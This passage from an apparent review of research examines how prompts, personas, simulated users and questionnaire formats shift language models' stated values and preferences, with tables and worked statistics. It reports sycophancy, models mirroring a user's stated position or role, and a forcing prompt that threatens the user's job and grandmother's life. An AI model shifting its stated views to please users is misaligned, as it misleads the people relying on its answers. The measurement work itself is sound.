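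The last column of the table needs more caution. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0, divide the utility of one outcome by that of another, and compare this ratio across contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. Between two typical contexts, the ratios differed by a factor of 1.55. In a tenth of the pairs, the largest ratio was more than 20 times the smallest, but a ratio can become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to 0.

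This ratio of utilities differs from the exchange rate of Mazeika and colleagues, which is a number of units. The two agree only if utility rises in proportion to quantity. Trhlik and colleagues find that the ratio of a human life's utility to that of a fixed sum of money varies by a factor of 1.89, and conclude that the price of a life can nearly double. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of the sum, the price could change far more. Suppose that one dollar has a utility of 0 and a life is worth a million dollars in one context. Multiplying the life's utility by 1.89 raises its price to more than 200 billion dollars. This figure is weak evidence of what a model would pay for anything, but the example shows that an exchange rate from a single context can be off by many orders of magnitude even if the ranking barely changes.

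The table also suggests that more capable models are more sensitive to context. On every measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most or tied with Qwen3, and the smallest Llama model changed the least. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that capable models are more consistent within one context, since a capable model may take more account of the task it has been given. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and if the small model's answers were noisier, that would also produce fewer significant differences.

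Trhlik and colleagues argue that context dependence comes from pre-training, because it appears in models from three countries and with two kinds of architecture. This argument is weak because all five models had also gone through post-training, and the study didn't compare any of them with its base version. The researchers also leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants to read. A Reddit post calls for opinions that suit Reddit, and a vlog script is written in the user's voice, so asking for one may amount to assigning a persona without naming it.

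In a smaller experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write texts on 100 topics in the five contexts and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The rankings of the models agreed only moderately across contexts (W = 0.66), which seems to conflict with the stable order that Didenko and colleagues found. But the median difference between a model's score and the baseline was only 0.3 percentage points, so small changes are enough to reorder the models.

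### Opposite preferences in one model

Unlike that study, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) also changed the model's character, and measured how its whole ranking of tasks changed. The researchers showed Google's Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, math problems and harmful requests. They then fitted utilities to its choices, both without a persona, which they call the Assistant, and with each of six personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character named Damien Kross.

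The rankings differed as the personas' descriptions suggest. The Assistant's least preferred tasks were harmful requests, such as how to bribe a company's employees into leaking information. The mathematician put writing stories at the bottom. One of the slacker's favorite tasks was a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals. The evil persona's least preferred tasks included naming three types of renewable energy.

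The evil persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so its preferences were closer to unrelated to the Assistant's than to the reverse of them. One set of utilities accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. Many tasks are neither kind nor cruel, and being evil doesn't determine whether one would rather write code or a poem. The two personas are opposed most clearly on harmful and constructive requests, which the evil prompt mentions explicitly. Among the other personas, most correlations were weakly positive, and the highest was 0.51, between the mathematician and the strategist.

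Measurement error can't explain such low correlations. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and fitted the utilities again on 200 tasks, the new utilities correlated at 0.975 with those of the Assistant without any prompt. The selection of personas did contribute to the low correlations. The researchers started with 15 candidates and kept ones whose preferences differed, because they wanted a varied set. The correlations therefore show how far the rankings can move when a prompt spells out a character's tastes in a paragraph, not how far a typical persona moves them. The prompts also state many of the preferences that the experiment then measures, as in Rozen and colleagues' study, which told models which value to hold.

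Each of these rankings can still be as orderly as the Assistant's. Consider a model with three roles and three tasks, a proof, a story and a summary:

| Role | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Proof | Story | Summary |
| Novelist | Story | Summary | Proof |
| Clerk | Summary | Proof | Story |

Each role has a complete ranking without a cycle, so each would pass a coherence test on its own. But if we pool the choices from all three roles, the model prefers the proof to the story, the story to the summary, and the summary to the proof, each in two roles out of three. These pooled preferences form a cycle. If there were only two roles with exactly opposite rankings, the pooled choices would split 50 to 50 on every pair, and the model would seem to have no preferences.

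A model could also have the same cycle in every role, which would make its preferences constant but incoherent. Coherence describes how choices within one role fit together, while constancy describes how similar rankings are across roles, so a result about one doesn't establish the other. Mazeika and colleagues found a low rate of cycles in large models, which is evidence of coherence under a bare prompt. That finding is compatible with both the correlation of 0.96 between writing tasks and the correlation of −0.146 between the Assistant and Damien Kross.

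A model's ranking seems to change more when the prompt gives more information about what to prefer. A writing task gives little and mostly reorders options that were nearly tied. A political label reversed GPT-4o's preference on social status, and a paragraph about a character's tastes produced a ranking almost unrelated to the original. No study has systematically varied the amount of information in a single model with the same set of choices, and the studies here use different models and questions.

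Gilg and colleagues also looked for something that the rankings share inside the model. They trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict the Assistant's utilities. The same probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.243 when the model played that persona, even though the Assistant's own utilities correlate negatively with them. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it for the other shifted how often the model chose a given task from about 5% to about 95%, on average across the six personas. The direction may therefore represent something like "good from the current character's point of view". But the same intervention had no comparable effect on a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B. And when the researchers trained a sadistic character into that model's weights instead of describing it in a prompt,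 a probe trained on the Assistant's preferences barely predicted the sadist's.

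## Changing who the model is talking to

The experiments so far set the role or the task in the prompt, and the other speaker mostly supplied a topic. But a model may also adapt to the person it is talking to. Its expressed values can shift with the information it has about that person, the opinions they voice, and pressure they keep up over many turns.

### "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO"

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 17 statements from a regular German survey of environmental attitudes. Seven measure affect, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit, and ten measure cognition, such as the belief that growth has natural limits. Affect and cognition are each scored from 0 to 10. When given no role, 19 of the 31 models scored higher than the average German on both.

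The researchers then gave six professional roles, including a chief financial officer (CFO) and an employee of an environmental organization, to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1. One version of the prompt assigned the role to the model ("You are a CFO") and the other assigned it to the user ("I am a CFO"). For each role, they measured how far the two scores moved from the baseline, with the same distance formula that Kim and colleagues used for the Moral Machine scores. These are the averages over the six roles:

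| Model | Role given to the model | Role given to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

These results are hardly any evidence for the plausible idea that a model that adapts easily to an assigned role also adapts easily to its user. GPT-5.2 moved least in both versions, but the order of Grok and Claude differed. With three models, the same one would come last in both versions a third of the time by chance.

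*VALUEFLOW* tests the same question better, with ten models, 500 prompts and 32 values. In one version, the researchers told the model to be a person who slightly or strongly values or rejects something. In the other, they showed it three short texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with, and told it to infer the user's values and respond accordingly. The models ranked in the same order both times, with Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 shifting most and Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 least. The user's texts produced less extreme shifts than the direct instruction. The matching order suggests that models more sensitive to an assigned persona are also more sensitive to the user, at least when the prompt asks them to adapt. The test doesn't show whether a model that adapts on request also adapts unasked, which is what Kunkel and colleagues tested.

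Claude's position differs between the studies, but the studies also used different versions of Claude and different roles. In one example from *VALUEFLOW*, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play a person who rejects the well-being of people close to them, but it has no similar reason to refuse to play a CFO.

GPT-5.2's average shift fell from 1.28 when the model had the role to 0.74 when the user had it. Kunkel and colleagues also report, however, that GPT-5.2 is the model least affected by who has the role, because its average positions over all roles differed by only 0.10 between the two versions. Those averages can hide a change in the size of the shifts, because the environmental employee raises the scores and an economic liberal lowers them, so their shifts can cancel out whether they are large or small.

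Kunkel and colleagues call the shift towards the user *sycophancy*, the tendency to mirror a user's beliefs, but the user in this test states a job, not an opinion. Many of the survey's statements are also in the first person ("It worries me when..."), so after "I am a CFO" a model could reasonably answer on the CFO's behalf. The researchers use the same "I am" wording to test how well models reproduce the attitudes of five groups of Germans, and there they count a shift towards the group as accuracy. Asking the model separately for the user's likely answer and its own could distinguish sycophancy from answering for the user.

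### Arguing with a copy of itself

A partner can also argue against whatever the model has just answered. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* with four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire and 1,613 scenarios, each with two possible actions that stand for different values. In one scenario, a son neglects his homework for computer games, and his parents can either talk it through with him or ban the games until he has finished his homework.

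After the model answered, a second copy of it saw the answer and argued for a different one, for up to nine rounds. The first copy could revise its choice after each round. The researchers used a copy so that a change of answer would be due to the arguments and not to a more capable opponent.

In the scenarios, Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9% of cases after a single round, while Mistral-7B held out most often. On the questionnaire, every model except Llama-3-8B tended to change its rating after the first round. To interpret these results, we need to know how often the answers would have changed without an argument. Du and colleagues also asked every question ten times without a partner and counted the questions for which the answer changed at least once:

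| Model | Questionnaire | Scenarios (choice of action) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

Random variation can't explain Llama's 91.9%, because its answer changed across ten repetitions in only 29.3% of the scenarios. We can learn very little from GLM4's changes on the questionnaire, because its rating of every item changed on repetition alone.

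Mistral never changed a questionnaire rating when the question was repeated, so something about the exchange with the partner must have changed its ratings. But perhaps any additional text would have had the same effect as the partner's argument, since Mistral's rating matched its original one only 20.5% of the time after minor changes to the prompt's wording. Testing Mistral with a partner who replies with an irrelevant remark would show how much of the change is due to persuasion.

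The choices in the scenarios look firm partly because there are only two options. When Du and colleagues added four more, such as a neutral one, the share of scenarios in which GLM4 changed its action when the scenario was repeated rose from 0% to 57.6%. Their scoring also affects the persuasion results, because it counts a question as changed from the first revision onwards, so the share of changed questions cannot fall from round to round. A model with a 10% chance of changing its answer at random in each round would have changed it at least once in 61% of cases by the ninth round (1 − 0.9⁹).

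### Ten turns with a user who takes sides

*Model vs. User* tracked the model's position turn by turn while a simulated user defended a particular value throughout the conversation. Gemma 4 31B played the user, and the assistants were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, such as a user considering leaving a stable job for a freer one. Five others set universalism against power, such as a manager choosing whether to spend a budget on their own department or on something that benefits the whole organization.

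The researchers varied whether they instructed the user and the assistant to favour a value. They instructed neither in one condition, only the user in two (one for each value), and both in four, where the two instructions favoured either the same value or opposite ones. When they instructed the assistant, they compared four ways of steering it, including a system prompt.

After each reply, they used a linear probe to score how strongly the conversation expressed each value. If a is the value that the models favour by default (self-direction or universalism) and b is its opposite, the model's position at turn t is

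A_t = z_a − z_b

where z is the probe's score for a value, in standard deviations from its average in the probe's training texts. The change over the conversation, which they call *net drift*, is the last position minus the first:

ND = A₁₀ − A₁

A positive ND means that the model moved towards its default value. Here is the net drift when the assistant had no instruction:

| Trade-off | Model | User takes no side | User argues for the default value | User argues against it |
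|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism or power | Qwen3-14B | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Universalism or power | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.18 |
| Universalism or power | Llama 3.1 70B | −0.01 | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Self-direction or security | Qwen3-14B | −0.87 | −0.70 | −1.18 |
| Self-direction or security | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Self-direction or security | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

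In every row, the model's final score, relative to its starting score, was 0.35 to 1.04 lower when the user argued against the default value than when the user argued for it.

But Qwen moved away from self-direction even when the user argued for it. The researchers explain that Qwen expresses self-direction strongly in its first reply, then settles at a milder level that reflects the user's influence. The user's first message is the same in every condition, so the first reply reflects the model's own default. The user's opinion seems to account for the smaller part of the drop. Qwen's self-direction fell by 0.87 with a user who took no side, and a user with an opinion changed that drop by only 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction.

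The fall was steepest when a system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction and the user argued for security. Qwen started at 2.10, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there, for a net drift of −1.96. Llama 3.1 70B declined gradually from 1.13 to 0.40, and the 8B version held steady. All three averaged above zero over the ten turns, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the system prompt had prevailed over the user.

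The researchers conclude that when the assistant and the user push toward opposite values, the model usually still favors its default value. The average position was on the default's side in 39 of 48 combinations of model, trade-off, steering method and direction. However, a model that falls from 2.1 to 0.2 still counts as favoring its default. Users rarely reversed the order of the two values, but they may still have weakened the model's preference.

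A model can also revert to its default values when nobody argues for them. When both the system prompt and the user favoured power, Llama 3.1 8B moved towards power for three or four turns and then drifted back, reaching the universalism side by turn 7. The researchers had another model check each reply and insert a reminder when the assistant strayed. This kept Llama 3.1 8B on the power side, but on self-direction and security the reminders worked no better than a single system prompt. Adding a steering direction to the activations made models revert less, but it could make their replies incoherent. When the researchers steered Qwen towards security and the user also argued for security, its replies scored 25 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 83.5 without steering.

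The results for power are less certain than those for security. In Qwen, the probe's scores on held-out texts correlated with the labels at 0.76 for security but only 0.24 for power. Because A_t is a difference, it can't show whether one value rose or the other fell.

### An instruction that fades without opposition

An instructed value can fade even when nobody argues against it. In the 100-turn test in *VALUEFLOW*, the effect of the benevolence instructions faded towards neutral although the researchers only asked the models one questionnaire item after another. Some of the fading in *Model vs. User* might therefore have happened whoever the model was talking to. Kovač and colleagues also found that rank-order stability fell in longer chats, although nobody challenged the characters' values.

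To measure how far a value has faded, researchers need to know how strongly the model expressed it at first, which may differ from what the instruction asked for. *VALUEFLOW* scores a reply between −10 (strongly opposes the value) and 10 (strongly supports it) by having a judge model rank it among five reference texts with known scores. In single replies, instructions to reject benevolence produced an average score of −3.3, and instructions to value it produced 6.5. Replies given instructions to reject conformity still averaged 4.7 for conformity. A researcher who measured drift from the instruction would count a reply that supports conformity as a large change, even though the model had never rejected conformity.

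### The error before the drift

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* is named for this kind of error. The researchers built about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had the respondent's background, a randomly assigned style of arguing, and a low, medium or high position on each axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map (traditional to secular, and survival to self-expression). GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B played the personas. Pairs of personas from different cultures discussed claims about topics such as limits on farmers' water use.

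Each persona had about six conversations of about ten turns. After each one, the model summarized the discussion and its likely effect on the persona's values, and later prompts included these summaries. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then placed the persona on a five-step scale for each axis, for example from strongly traditional to strongly secular.

Many personas failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations. Under the strict rule, a persona must at least lean towards its assigned side. The lenient rule also accepts a balanced position.

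| Model | Off target in the first two conversations (strict) | Off target (lenient) | Later drift (strict) | Later drift (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 47.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 52.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.9% | 62.9% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

For every GPT-4o persona that drifted later, about 29 were off target from the start. The researchers treat the percentages as approximate because judging values from a conversation is subjective, but a gap this large would remain even if the judge made many errors.

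The misses reduced the share of personas with a middle position on both axes from 19.8% of the assigned profiles to between 6.6% and 13.0% of the final ones, depending on the model. They raised the share of traditional, survival-oriented personas from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%. A simulated society would therefore have too few moderates, even though hardly any individual persona seemed to change.

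The style of arguing was the most consistent predictor of whether a persona was off target. The odds of a miss were three to five times as high if the persona's style was to persuade its partner. The researchers suspect that an instruction to persuade brings out arguments that work well in general rather than ones that reflect the persona's own values. If so, having a partner to persuade affects the persona's values even before the partner says anything.

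Background details also seem to make it harder for the models to express a persona's assigned values. When the researchers gave 82 personas only their assigned values, without details such as age, country or religion, the share on target by the strict rule rose from 44.2% to 71.0% for GPT-4o and from 32.1% to 39.0% for Gemma. The comparison is imperfect because these 82 personas covered all combinations of positions evenly, while the main sample contained many moderates, whom the models struggle to play. Drift was slightly higher in this smaller test, at 8.5% for Gemma, but that is only seven personas.

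### Why low drift and marked drift are compatible

Qwen lost nearly all of its instructed self-direction within two turns, yet at most 6.4% of the World Values Survey personas drifted over six conversations. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Study | Partner | Length | Starting point | What counts as change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model vs. User* | A user who may defend one value throughout | 10 turns | The first reply | Any movement of the probe's score |
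| *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* | About six different personas in turn | About 60 turns in total | The first two conversations | A different position on a five-step scale |
| *VALUEFLOW* | Nobody who argues | 100 turns | The first answers after the instruction | Movement of the intensity of the value |
| Du and colleagues | A copy of the model that opposes its answer | Up to 9 rounds | The first answer | Any revision, even a single step |

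The personas drifted little even though they talked for about six times as long as the assistants in *Model vs. User*, so conversation length does not explain the difference. The partners may explain part of it, because a user who argues for security for ten turns always pushes the model the same way, while six partners from different cultures may push in different directions and partly cancel each other's influence. The personas' prompts also included summaries of their earlier positions, whereas the models in *VALUEFLOW* received their instruction only once.

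The scoring rule also misses some movement. Under the lenient rule, a persona can go from strongly secular to balanced without counting as having drifted. The researchers also compare the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two. If the judge's overall verdict works roughly like an average, the comparison misses about a third of any later change.

The starting point probably matters most. Suppose a researcher assigns a persona a strongly secular position (scored 2, where 0 is balanced). The persona's first message scores 2, its second scores 0, and it stays at 0 for six conversations. *Model vs. User* subtracts the first message's score from the last, which gives −2, a large drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* compares the first two conversations with the overall result, and both are balanced, so by its method the persona has not drifted. Under the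 strict rule, the persona is off target from the outset.

Qwen behaved roughly as in this example. The first two conversations contain about 19 turns, nearly twice as many as a whole conversation in *Model vs. User*, so some of the personas that seem to have failed before the drift may have started out with the right values and lost them within a few messages. Early loss can't explain every failure, since removing the background details helped even though the conversations were otherwise set up in the same way. This suggests that some failures come from the models misplaying the description itself. Judging each persona's opening message separately would show how many never expressed their assigned values and how many lost them early.

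## How the way of asking changes the answer

When researchers change a model's role, topic or conversation partner, they usually keep the elicitation format the same, which makes the comparison fair but hides the format's influence. If a format pushes a model towards high ratings, it probably does so with and without a persona, so the two sets of answers will look alike partly because of the format. Putting a questionnaire into a C++ program reordered ChatGPT's priorities in 2023, and much smaller changes in format can also matter.

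### Making a model pick a side

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one answer.

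Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models, most of them from 2023, without such an instruction. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked an answer, and the fourth GPT model picked one for a single statement. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model said it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals, so the models mostly did respond to the statements, but in ways the test can't score.

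Next, the researchers added instructions of increasing force, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 gave hardly any valid answers whatever the instruction. GPT-3.5 complied at least 80% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned dire consequences. The choice of instruction therefore determines which models can be scored. Röttger and colleagues argue that we learn little about a model from a position it takes only when forced.

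*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the forced format because it allows consistent, large-scale comparisons and because earlier work found that models lean the same way on different political tests. The study limits its conclusions to positions on this test. This defense is reasonable if the format affects all models alike, but the forcing instructions affected GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 very differently.

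Newer models still leave many questionnaire items unanswered. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires in English and Chinese to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with up to five attempts per item, they got no valid answer for 13% of the items. The share ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was higher in English (17%) than in Chinese (9%).

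These gaps can distort value scores. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 27% of the loyalty items and 22% of the purity items had no answer. The researchers average the remaining answers, so a model's loyalty score may depend on which loyalty items it answered. The letter method of Kovač and colleagues leaves no gaps, but only because it hides cases where a model would not have answered.

When Röttger and colleagues let models answer in free text instead of multiple choice, the positions they expressed changed again. Free text is closer to how most people use chatbots, but someone has to classify the replies, which adds a source of error that multiple-choice answers don't have.

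### Small changes in wording

Röttger and colleagues also tested ten minimal rewordings of the question in front of each statement, such as "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion". They used the two models that had complied best, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. These are the two wordings they single out for each model, on axes that run from −10 (left, libertarian) to 10 (right, authoritarian):

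| Model | Wording | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Asks how it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks how it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tells it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Changing the wording moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral by about three points each, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording, but their individual answers were less stable. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

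The temperature was 0, so random sampling can't explain the contradictions. Moral robustness would not capture them because it is calculated from repeats with identical wording.

In 2026, Shao and colleagues compared two differently worded prompts with the same answer options and rules. GPT-5.4's ratings changed relatively little, while some other models' ratings changed considerably more. Of the seven questionnaires, ratings changed most on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The researchers ran one prompt in April and the other in late June, and providers may have updated their models in between, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

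### The order of the items

In their study of value inertia, Lee and colleagues checked whether the order of presentation had produced the consistent answers. They gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 60 personas in the original order and in random order. These are the average scores, after subtracting the average rating:

| Foundation | Original order | Rank | Random order | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
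| Care | 0.60 | 1 | 0.14 | 2 |
| Purity | 0.28 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Loyalty | −0.05 | 3 | −0.35 | 5 |
| Fairness | −0.29 | 4 | 0.04 | 3 |
| Authority | −0.54 | 5 | −0.08 | 4 |

Loyalty moves by two ranks and the other foundations by one each, so ΣD² = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. With five foundations, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6

The average ranking after shuffling agreed little with the original ranking of the five foundations. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 would agree with the original at least as well. Lee and colleagues reported correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between the ranking without a persona and the average ranking with personas, where 0.90 means that two neighboring foundations swapped places. If the figures are comparable, shuffling changed the average ranking more than personas did.

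The researchers conclude the opposite, that the moral orientation is stable. They note that care stays positive and authority negative, and they report a Pearson correlation of 0.77. But authority has moved almost to zero, and the five pairs of scores in the table correlate at only 0.49. Perhaps they calculated the 0.77 from the individual questions instead of the five averages.

There are other reasons not to rely too much on this check. Lee and colleagues don't say which model it covers. In the original order, the check's fairness score is negative and its purity score is positive, but all seven models in their main results have the reverse. Swapped labels would explain this, and wouldn't affect the correlation if the labels were swapped in both columns.

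It is also unclear what they shuffled. They introduce the check as a test of whether the order of the answer options matters, but then describe randomizing the order of the items. Their sample prompts show each item on its own. If the check did the same, the order of the items could not affect the model's answers. A different draw of personas is unlikely to explain the change, because separate sets of 200 personas agreed at 0.99, and sets of 60 should agree almost as well. The check may have put several items into one prompt, or it may have shuffled the answer options.

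Item order has mattered in other tests. In a study reviewed by Röttger and colleagues, Motoki and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test in 100 random orders and found that the results varied substantially.

Lee and colleagues also argue that making the model choose an option reveals an existing order of values instead of creating one, because the order is similar with and without personas. But the model had to choose in both conditions, so if the forced format favors certain foundations, that could explain the high correlation between them. Testing the claim would require comparing forced answers with free ones.

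### One item at a time or the whole questionnaire

When a model answers many items in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the context for later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this effect in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, including activities, foods, animals and social groups, and asked them in pairs. For example, one pair asks whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding.

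Instead of letting the model answer the first question, he inserted "Yes" or "No" as if the model had said it, and compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" to the second question. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so that token must be the cause of any difference. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Average change in the probability of "Yes" | Pairs in which an earlier "Yes" makes a later "Yes" more likely |
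|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.71 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.17 | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.17 | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.09 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.07 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.06 | 36% |

In most models, an earlier answer changed the probability of a later answer by 6 to 22 percentage points, but it didn't consistently make the second answer resemble the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" less likely in about four out of five pairs.

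The system prompt can also reverse the direction in which one answer influences the next. With a prompt to answer as a random adult in an opinion survey, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's first answer pulled the second in the same direction in 12% of pairs. With a prompt to be a helpful assistant, it did so in 81%. This complicates studies of personas, because changing the role could change how a model's answers influence one another as well as the answers themselves.

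Armstrong traced the effect to the models' activations. In each model, answering "Yes" instead of "No" shifts the activations along roughly the same direction regardless of topic. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of it. However, he inserted the first answers instead of letting the models choose them, and none of the questions came from a values questionnaire. We don't know how strongly a rating of 5 on one of Schwartz's portraits influences a model's rating of the next.

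Asking each item in a separate prompt keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones, but Rozen and colleagues deliberately put all their items into one prompt so that the model could take its earlier answers into account. The human-like structure they found may therefore come partly from that influence. Repeating the test with a different item order for each respondent would at least keep any single order from producing the structure.

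### Agreeing regardless of the question

Some respondents agree with nearly everything. This is a *response bias*, a tendency to prefer one end of the scale whatever the item is about. To detect it, psychologists mix items that express a trait (*forward-keyed*) with items that express its opposite (*reverse-keyed*). Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

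Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary. They assume that respondent i's answer to item j is

x_ij = m + k_j (θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is noise. The sign k_j is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. If F and R are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of items, the noise largely averages out, leaving

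F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

We can solve these equations for the trait and the bias:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose three respondents fill in a worry questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, so that m = 3:

| Respondent | F | R | Trait θ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worrier without bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A model that answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A slightly worried model with a bias | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

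If the questionnaire had only forward-keyed items, the second respondent would seem as worried as the first, and the third would seem more worried.

In the same model, the correlation ρ between F and R is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high F tend to have low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because F and R then rise together. The share of the variation between respondents that is due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

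Meyer and colleagues gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. In people, the correlation ρ was between −0.69 and −0.82, so bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation, depending on the trait. In models, ρ was between 0.61 and 0.81, and bias accounted for 81% to 90%. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but all the correlations were still positive without them.

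This finding concerns differences between models. If every developer trained its models to be equally calm, bias would account for most of the variation in their answers about calmness, even if the models answered according to content. But Meyer and colleagues' estimates mostly place the models close to the midpoint on each trait, which suggests that content had little effect on many models' answers.

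The panel also included many small models, and about half of the open ones had at most 7.5 billion parameters. On another of the study's measures, average bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. More capable models therefore seem less biased, but the profiles of even leading models such as GPT-5.4 changed substantially between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

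### Answer order, labels and scales

Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the answer options for every item didn't remove response bias. If a model always favors the first option, the reversal turns a tendency to agree into a tendency to disagree, but the bias still affects all the items in the same way. They suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items, which would separate bias from content without requiring new items, but they didn't test this.

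Pairwise choices have the same problem, because a model may favor whichever option is labeled A. In some of Meyer and colleagues' tasks, models chose between gambles. When the riskier gamble was A as often as B, the models' choices no longer showed a consistent attitude to risk. Asking in both orders solves part of the problem. Suppose a model picks honesty over loyalty 95% of the time when honesty is A, but only 45% of the time when it is B. The log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 2.94 and −0.20. Half their sum, 1.37, is the preference for honesty, and half their difference, 1.57, is the preference for A. Without the label bias, the model would pick honesty about 80% of the time, compared with the 70% found by averaging the two percentages.

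The number of answer options can matter too. GLM4 became much less consistent when Du and colleagues added four options to the original two, though the new options also included different kinds of answers. An even number of options leaves no middle choice, so a model that would otherwise give a balanced answer must lean one way. That would explain some of the difference between forced and free answers on the Political Compass Test, where many free replies argued for both sides.

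Response bias matters for values because the standard questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items. Every portrait in Schwartz's questionnaire describes someone who holds the value, and agreeing with a scored item in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire always raises a foundation's score. Subtracting each respondent's average answer, as researchers do for Schwartz's values, removes a bias that raises all the ratings equally. Costa and colleagues reported moral ratings without this correction. Their models' average rating across the five foundations was 4.2 as the Christmas traditionalist and 2.1 as the skeptical statistician. Subtracting these averages shrinks the gap between the two personas on purity from 3.4 points to about 1.4. Without reverse-keyed items, we can't tell whether the other 2 points reflect a real difference in how much the two characters care about morality or whether the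 statistician persona simply makes models choose low numbers.

### Why a repeatable score can still be biased

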